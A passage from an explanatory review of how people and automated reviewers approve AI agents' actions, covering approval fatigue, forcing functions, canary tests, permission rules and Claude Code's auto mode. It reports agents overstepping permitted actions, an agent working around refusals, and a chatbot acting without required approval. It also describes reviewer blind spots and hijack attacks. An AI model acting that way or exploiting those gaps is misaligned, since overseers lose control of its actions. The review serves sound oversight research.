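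Another problem is that among participants who missed the deception, trust tended to rise more if they had seen the reminder or the alert. Some took the warnings as evidence that the system was well protected. Among people who got the alert, those who missed the deception also rated the experience as more pleasant than those who noticed it (4.59 against 3.96 out of 5). A company that judged its warnings by user satisfaction could therefore choose ones that falsely reassure people.

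### Deciding before seeing the advice

All these designs act after the agent has made its proposal, when the easiest response is to accept it. Another approach is to make people think first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people who made decisions about nutrition with advice from a simulated AI. In one design, participants decided for themselves before they saw the advice, and could then change their answer. Another made them wait for the advice, and a third showed it only on request. The researchers call these cognitive forcing functions, a term for anything that interrupts quick, automatic thinking.

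People who used these designs were less likely to follow wrong advice than people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away. They also liked the designs less, and gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced overreliance most. On average, the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the approvers who most need to improve might improve the least.

Participants could choose a meal without help, but an approver who has never seen a shell command can't decide in advance which command the agent should run. They can usually say what result they expect, so the software could ask, "What should the auditor receive?" before the invoice request appears. An approver who answers "summary totals" can then compare that answer with the attachment.

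If the approver set the task, the software may not need to ask for their view, because the original instruction already records it. Showing that instruction, such as "summary totals only", beside the preview gives them the same standard of comparison and takes almost no time. Asking is more useful when the approver didn't write the instruction but knows enough about the task to answer.

### Reasons before approval

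Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this idea to AI agents. They argue that overseeing agents wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires, and that developers should design against this. Two of their many remedies require approvers to put their thinking into words. In the first, approvers record their own view or decision before they see the agent's recommendation. In the second, the software prompts them with a question at high-stakes moments, such as what assumption the approval rests on or what evidence would change their mind.

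The argument for asking approvers to state their reasons is that people can click by reflex but can't write an explanation that way. An approver who tries to write why report.csv is safe to send may realise that they don't know what it contains. The answers also leave a record of the approver's reasons that a colleague can examine later, unlike a bare "y". Mitchell and colleagues propose this but don't test it.

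Its most obvious cost is time. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs about 23 seconds to write a 15-word reason, without counting the time to think of it. With 60 requests an hour, typing alone would take 23 minutes. At $60 an hour, each reason costs about $0.38. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and writing a reason raises the chance of catching it by 10 percentage points, the reason pays for itself only when the loss would exceed:

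```
$0.38 ÷ (1/1,000 × 0.10) = $3,800
```

The 10-point figure is a guess, but the calculation supports Mitchell and colleagues' restriction to high-stakes moments. If an organisation asked for reasons only where one in 50 requests was harmful, the threshold would fall to $190.

Reasons may also become boilerplate. "Routine report to the auditor" would fit every email in the invoice task, including the harmful one, and after a few days an approver could paste it without thinking. Asking the agent to draft the reason would be even easier. A more specific question can make boilerplate harder to use. "Why do you approve?" invites a general answer, but the answer to "What will the auditor receive?" depends on the particular file. A reviewer can check that answer, and so can software if the question is simple enough.

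A written reason also puts the approver on record. If the request concealed the raw invoice rows, an approver who wrote "routine report" would later look careless, even though they may have had no way of knowing about the rows. Approvers who fear this may write reasons to protect themselves instead of working out whether the action is safe.

### Answers that auditors may check

False or automatic answers were a problem before AI agents. In *Improving security decisions with polymorphic and audited dialogs* (2007), José Brustoloni and Ricardo Villamarín-Salomón described software that asked people about the context of a decision, such as whether they had expected an email attachment, and used the answers to allow the action or advise against it. People could get past these questions by giving whatever answer let them continue. To counter this, the software kept changing the form of the questions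 and warned users that auditors might check their answers.

*Improving Computer-System Security with Polymorphic Warning Dialogs and Security-Conditioning Applications* (Villamarín Salomón, 2009) describes two experiments in which participants played office workers with ten emails to process, each with an attachment. Two attachments were necessary for the job and eight were unjustified risks. In the first experiment, the questions appeared with their options in random order, and the button to open the attachment stayed inactive for a few seconds. In the second, a final message warned that auditors would see the answers. Anyone who then opened a risky attachment was locked out of their email for three minutes the first time and six minutes each time after that, and from the third time also lost $1 of their pay.

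| Design | Participants | Risky attachments opened, before and after | Necessary attachments opened, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing questions | 13 | 79% → 52% | 100% → 96% |
| Audited answers with penalties | 7 | 66% → 27% | 100% → 100% |

Neither design made people refuse many of the attachments they needed, and neither significantly changed how long the work took. Designers should want these results, but the evidence for them is thin. The groups were tiny, and everyone used the ordinary email program first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Villamarín Salomón also excluded people who opened fewer than half of the risky attachments in the first round. Some of those who remained had probably done unusually badly by chance and would have improved anyway. Participants got the audit together with guidance, penalties and questions that changed, so its separate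 effect is unknown.

Some participants resented the penalties and thought they were unfair, partly because they had trusted a message that seemed to come from a colleague and the auditors' notice didn't explain the mistake well. On average, participants rated their willingness to recommend the system at 1.9 out of 5. A version that rewarded safe choices with praise and prizes scored 3.4 and reduced risky choices more, although it was tested on different people with a different mix of emails. The improvement from rewards also lasted through several weeks in which participants used only ordinary software.

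### Planted test requests

Auditors know the right answer to a planted test in advance. Villamarín Salomón suggested that auditors send employees test emails with a hidden label, so that software could judge the response and give feedback within seconds. This intrudes less on employees' privacy than reading their real messages. Mitchell and colleagues propose the same kind of test for AI agents, which they call "canaries". If an approver misses a planted error, the organisation could give them a break, move them to other work or retrain them.

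Approving a test must do no harm, so the software can change only the text on the screen, as in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. At work, it should also reveal the test as soon as the approver answers and then show the real request, so that correctly refusing the test doesn't block legitimate work.

Measuring an approver's unsafe approval rate with tests takes time. Suppose an approver handles 360 requests a day and one in 100 is a test. In 20 working days they will answer 72 tests. If they approve 24% of them, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. A team of ten would reach the same total in two days, so tests are better suited to comparing screens or detecting a decline across a team than to grading individuals. Some tests should be harmless requests that look odd, because otherwise an approver could get a perfect score by refusing anything unusual.

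Used as training, tests make dangerous requests less rare, which might keep people looking for them, as bursts of frequent targets did in Wolfe and colleagues' baggage experiments. The tests could also cause more false alarms. In Li and colleagues' study, more than 90% of participants who noticed a deception with the reminder or the alert said they expected to be more careful in future. But they said this only minutes later, and the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study seemed to become less watchful again after a single uneventful task. Occasional tests throughout the year are therefore more promising than one training day, though nobody has yet compared the two for approvals of agents' actions.

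Approvers may also learn to recognise the tests instead of the dangers. If one real request in 1,000 is harmful and one in 100 is a test, about ten of every eleven requests an approver should reject are tests. If the tests all involve strange addresses, people will check addresses and miss raw invoice rows. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this risk by citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops working well once it becomes a target. They also warn that monitoring approvers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results in performance reviews.

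Tests can damage approvers' trust in both the approval screen and their employer. An approver who knows that some requests are fake may think a suspicious real one is probably another test and answer it carelessly. An organisation can reduce both problems by telling people in advance that tests occur, explaining every miss immediately and reporting results for teams instead of individuals. Penalising people for missing tests gives them a strong reason to refuse every doubtful request, which would lower the unsafe approval rate without improving anyone's judgement.

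## Asking less often: plans, standing rules and automated review

Delays, questions and planted tests are meant to improve people's answers to a stream of requests, and most of them take up more of the approver's time. An agent can instead send fewer requests by asking once about a whole plan, stopping only at chosen checkpoints, following rules that the user wrote in advance, or submitting its actions to an automated reviewer. These arrangements differ in what the person still decides and what they can know when deciding.

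| Arrangement | What the person decides in the invoice case | What they can know when deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Whether this email goes out | What report.csv contains, if they open it |
| Approving a plan | Whether to send the auditor a report at all | The intended steps, but not the contents of a file that doesn't exist yet |
| Checking at a checkpoint | Whether the work so far is right | What report.csv contains, if the agent stops after writing it |
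| Standing rule | Whether emails of this kind may go out | Nothing about this particular email |
| Automated review | What to tell the agent at the start, and any action the reviewer returns | Often nothing about the email until it has gone |

### When to stop for a check

A plan is easy to correct because the agent hasn't started work, and users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans. But reviewing a plan can't catch mistakes the agent makes later, such as copying the wrong rows into a file. Someone has to check the work in progress to catch those, and the agent needs some way of choosing when to stop for that check.

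In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat this as a problem of saving time. They first watched eight people use commercial agents for tasks such as planning a trip. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but one said they would rather do a task themselves than check every step. When the result was wrong, people usually went through the agent's steps from the beginning, found the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

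The researchers turned this pattern into a formula. Suppose the person has confirmed everything up to step i, and the agent will next stop after step j. The expected time to finish the task is:

```
T(i, j) = confirm(j)
        + P(no error) × V(j)
        + Σ P(first error at m) × [inspect(i+1 to m) + correct(m)
                                   + redo(m to j) + V(m − 1)]
```

V(k) is the shortest expected time to finish from step k, and the sum covers every step m from i+1 to j. The first line is the time the check takes, which always counts. The second covers the case where all the steps are right and the agent continues from j. The rest covers the cases where a step is wrong, so the person inspects the steps one at a time up to the first error and corrects it, and the agent redoes everything from there. A program starts from the last step, where there is always a check, and works backwards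 to find the checkpoints that give the lowest expected total time.

Take two remaining steps, each of which the agent gets right 85% of the time. If every check, inspection and redone step takes one minute, a single check at the end gives an expected time of 2.39 minutes, and a check after each step gives 3.06. (Correction time is the same either way, so these figures leave it out.) If redoing a step takes ten minutes instead of one, the single check gives 7.15 minutes and the two checks give 6.24, so the extra check now saves time. For two equally reliable steps, the formula reduces to a simple rule. An extra check between them saves time when:

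```
c < q × (d + r ÷ p)
```

Here c is the time a check takes, d the time to inspect a step, r the time to redo one, p the chance that the agent gets a step right, and q the chance that it gets the step wrong. If redoing a step takes ten minutes and the agent is right 85% of the time, the extra check is worthwhile if it takes less than about two minutes. At 99% reliability, it must take less than seven seconds. Under this model, fewer checks are therefore worthwhile as agents improve.

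Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping basket, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the error came early, made almost no difference when it came in the middle, and added 4.5% when it came late.

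The saving would be smaller in ordinary use, because every task in this comparison contained an error. At the reliability the researchers assumed, an agent would complete about a third of such tasks without errors, and extra checks on those runs would only add time. The experiment also didn't compare the checkpoints with approving every action.

A more serious limitation for approvals is that the model counts only time. It treats emailing raw invoice rows to the auditor as a step that can be redone, although it can't be. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions account for more than time and always stop before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. The model also assumes that a check finds any error, but participants in the preliminary study failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. An error missed at a checkpoint can do lasting damage because the model then treats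 all the earlier work as correct.

### Rules that put off the decision

A standing rule settles a whole class of actions before the agent starts. In Yan's August 2026 experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

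One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the actions that an automated reviewer passed to them. The third group set four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran without an approval request.

| | Every action | Automated reviewer first | User-written rules |
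|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment for differences between actions and their order, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer, but that difference wasn't reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. The rules cut the number of requests by about 40%. They didn't clearly save time over one day, though people would write them only once.

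The rules protected people so poorly because most of the rules just required the agent to ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreach. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision. For access to private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never", although both actions in that category were overreach and a "never" rule would have blocked them without stopping anything useful. Participants had no way of knowing what the agent would do later, and "never" rules did block 11 actions that the tasks required. But some participants also went against their own stated wishes, approving 24 of the 56 requests for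 actions they had earlier said the agent should never take.

Participants in all three groups reported high control, even though one design let through about 50% more overreach than another. A company would not have discovered this difference by asking its users whether they felt in control.

### What the experiment can and can't show

The groups differed in several ways, including when people decided, how many requests they saw and how broad their choices were. The result therefore applies to the design as a whole and doesn't show that writing one's own rules makes people careless.

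The approval rates, 66.8% against 40.3%, need to be compared with particular care because the two groups didn't answer the same requests. People asked about every action answered requests about all seven overreach actions, but people with rules were asked only about the actions they had marked "ask". Those who would have refused an action may have marked it "never", which would have left their refusals out of the rate. This can't explain the whole gap, because 60% of all overreach actions in the rules group went ahead, counting those that ran or stopped automatically.

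Assignment to the three groups was also random only at first. Yan later recruited more people for the rules group alone because it was small, and these people might have differed from the rest. But the late recruits don't account for the result. When Yan repeated the analysis with only the initial sample, which had 16 people in the rules group, the gap between that group and the one that approved every action was slightly larger, at 25.0 points. Initial groups of 16, 34 and 44 would be unlikely if people had an equal chance of being assigned to each. Some people may have given up while writing their rules, which would make the groups less comparable.

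The experiment does not show why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules already protected them, or that an action they had told the agent to ask about was acceptable in principle. They also had nothing at stake, because the agent spent no real money and read no real messages.

Better rules might still work. Yan suggests showing people which actions would need their approval before they choose "ask", and offering narrower rules based on their past answers, such as one that allows messages to a particular recipient. In the invoice case, however, if the user accepted such a rule for the auditor after a few harmless emails, the agent would send report.csv without asking. The user needs a rule about what the file contains, and software would have to inspect the file to apply it.

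Even broad rules depend on software that can sort actions correctly. Yan built a program that uses a language model to categorize each tool from its description. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. It doesn't read the arguments of individual calls, so it would treat an email of totals the same as an email of raw rows.

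### How auto mode decides

Yan's automated reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to people, along with only three that the tasks required. People then approved 46% of the overreach. Claude Code's auto mode normally blocks a dangerous action itself instead of relying on a person to reject it.

Anthropic describes three levels of checking. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead immediately, as do actions covered by a user's narrow "allow" rules. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, since the user can normally review and reverse them later. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and the creation of sub-agents, goes to the automated reviewer. Auto mode suspends "allow" rules that would let the agent run any program, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the reviewer.

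The reviewer is a language model that works in two stages. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, it reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step. It checks the action against a list of more than 20 prohibitions, such as sending internal data outside the company, then against a list of exceptions, and then against what the user asked for. Anything the agent chose to do on its own initiative counts as unauthorised.

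The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and the results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. In the invoice case, the reviewer would therefore receive the words "summary totals only" and the command that created report.csv, but not the contents of the invoices. It could catch the error only if the command showed that the agent was copying rows.

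When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. The agent may also ask the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If nobody is there to answer, as in an automated job, the program stops. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. To do one of these, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

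The person therefore decides what the agent should do, which rules apply, and what happens when the agent gets stuck. The automated reviewer allows actions without asking the person, who may never learn of them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so this division of work now extends well beyond programmers.

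### How much the reviewer catches

In the experiment, the 1,053 paid testers refused 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. It missed 116, and testers refused only 6 of those, or about 5%. Under these conditions, also asking a person to approve every command would have added almost no protection.

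The reviewer does somewhat worse on real cases. Anthropic collected 52 dangerous actions that agents attempted in its employees' sessions, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a set of proposed changes, as permission to overwrite the project's history. People can make the same mistake by treating a general instruction as consent to everything the agent does to carry it out.

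The reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. At these rates, if 10 of 1,000 actions were dangerous, it would miss about two of them and block about four harmless ones. Its quick first stage alone would have missed fewer dangerous actions (6.6%) but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A mistaken block also causes little disruption, since the agent usually finds another way to do the task.

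Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model graded how harmful each session's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Actions the user hadn't explicitly requested caused serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

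These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, there would be 63 manual sessions with serious harm and 72 auto mode sessions, which would reverse the comparison. Users also chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work. The grading model could have made mistakes too, but random mistakes alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

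Outside organisations have tested auto mode with attacks. Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack the agent through planted instructions, and none succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time with no permission checks, so the models provided nearly all of this protection.

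### What a model reviewer should see

More information doesn't always help an automated reviewer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against customers' reviews. Half of the recommendations broke one of the customer's requirements. The researchers varied how much the recommending assistant said about its checks, from nothing to a detailed claim that it had verified every requirement.

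Detailed accounts made the reviewers reject more good recommendations. They wrongly rejected 39% of these without an account and 60% with a detailed one. They caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average at every level of detail, and their d′, which measures the ability to tell good from bad, hardly changed. The increase in wrong rejections was large in three of the reviewer models and small in the other two, both from Anthropic. The worst affected model rejected almost all the good recommendations, and was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

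The customer reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, and about 60% of the mistaken rejections cited this problem. Adding the names reduced mistaken rejections, but a longer account still increased them in the same three models. Chen and colleagues used simple tasks in which the evidence of an error was always visible, so their results don't show whether a long account could hide a subtler error. But they are a second reason to keep an agent's own account from its reviewer, as auto mode does.

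Evidence of what an action does is more useful than the agent's account of it. Neither an approver nor an automated reviewer can tell from the command `make clean` what it will delete. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs each command in a sealed environment before anyone approves it. Caper records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted, and gives a short report to a model reviewer. Caper keeps the changes if the reviewer approves them; otherwise, it restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

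The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a routine command secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless counterpart with the same request and command. The table shows how one model reviewer performed when it was given different information.

| Information for the reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
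| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, the reviewer could prevent harm only by being stricter with all commands. Predictions reduced harm further but left the reviewer just as strict with harmless commands. With observed effects, it could distinguish harmful commands from harmless ones. In a separate example, a command to update a database also deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the command.

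On the same 102 tasks, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode and 6.9% when Caper replaced it in Claude Code. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 10.0%. The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer and a Chinese model as the agent, so these figures don't measure the product that Anthropic's customers use. The comparison is still fair because both designs used the same two models.

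Caper adds little delay, with a median of about three seconds for the reviewer's decision and about half a second for the sealed run of an allowed command. But it can undo only what happens inside the sealed environment. It couldn't take back the invoice email once it was sent, though it could cut off the network, let the attempt fail, and report which file the agent had tried to send and where. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that a malicious program could detect the test and do nothing harmful until it ended. They tested only model reviewers, so it is unknown whether such a report would help people as much.

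### The dispute over constant approval

Anthropic argues that people who must approve every command make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Amazon has reached a similar view. In an interview reported in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones.

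Amazon instead sets fixed prohibitions on destructive actions, caps each agent's access, and uses software to generate narrower permissions for each task. Every agent has its own identity in the logs, linked to the employee it works for, and whoever deployed it remains responsible for what it does. According to Clubic, a French technology site, Brandwine said that people still make the decisions, but that Amazon wants to use their strengths and avoid unfairly making them decide over and over.

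Brandwine also finds, as one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees did, that an agent may respond to a refusal without a reason by trying another way. Explaining the reason, for example that the action would disrupt a live system, gave much better results. Auto mode and Caper both return a reason with each block, whereas a person who presses "n" often gives none. Brandwine's account is based on Amazon's experience, and the interview reports no measurements.

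Amazon has meanwhile added human review elsewhere. After a series of outages, it began to require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every code change made with AI, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon disputes that AI-written code caused the outages. It attributes the one incident that directly involved AI tools to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal page, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The two policies are compatible because a senior engineer who reviews a finished change makes one decision and can see the whole change, while someone who approves each command makes many decisions with little information. But the new policy could overload senior engineers too if agents produce changes faster than the engineers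 can read them.

One argument against replacing people with automated review is that it can leave users with little control. Michael and Roesner studied 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that the agents often forced users to choose between frequent approval requests and an automated reviewer that they could barely inspect or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and users could not approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking.

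The choice wasn't always visible to the user either. Michael and Roesner saw the Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. The only way they found to turn this behaviour off was to block the tool. Someone who chose that setting would reasonably believe they were deciding on each action, when software was sometimes deciding for them. Codex, by contrast, had a clear switch for automated review, which was off by default.

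This trade-off applies to current products and may not be permanent. Twelve of the 21 proposals reduce the work of setting permissions, and 12 enforce them without relying on an AI model's judgement, so the same rule always gives the same result. Five do both. But only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, whereas most of the commercial agents did.

Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. It still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when Claude makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Users have to arrange this in advance, because auto mode won't necessarily ask. Claude Code applies most of the user's own rules before the automated reviewer, so an organisation could write an "ask" rule for the few commands that change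 its live systems and give whoever answers enough time to read each command.
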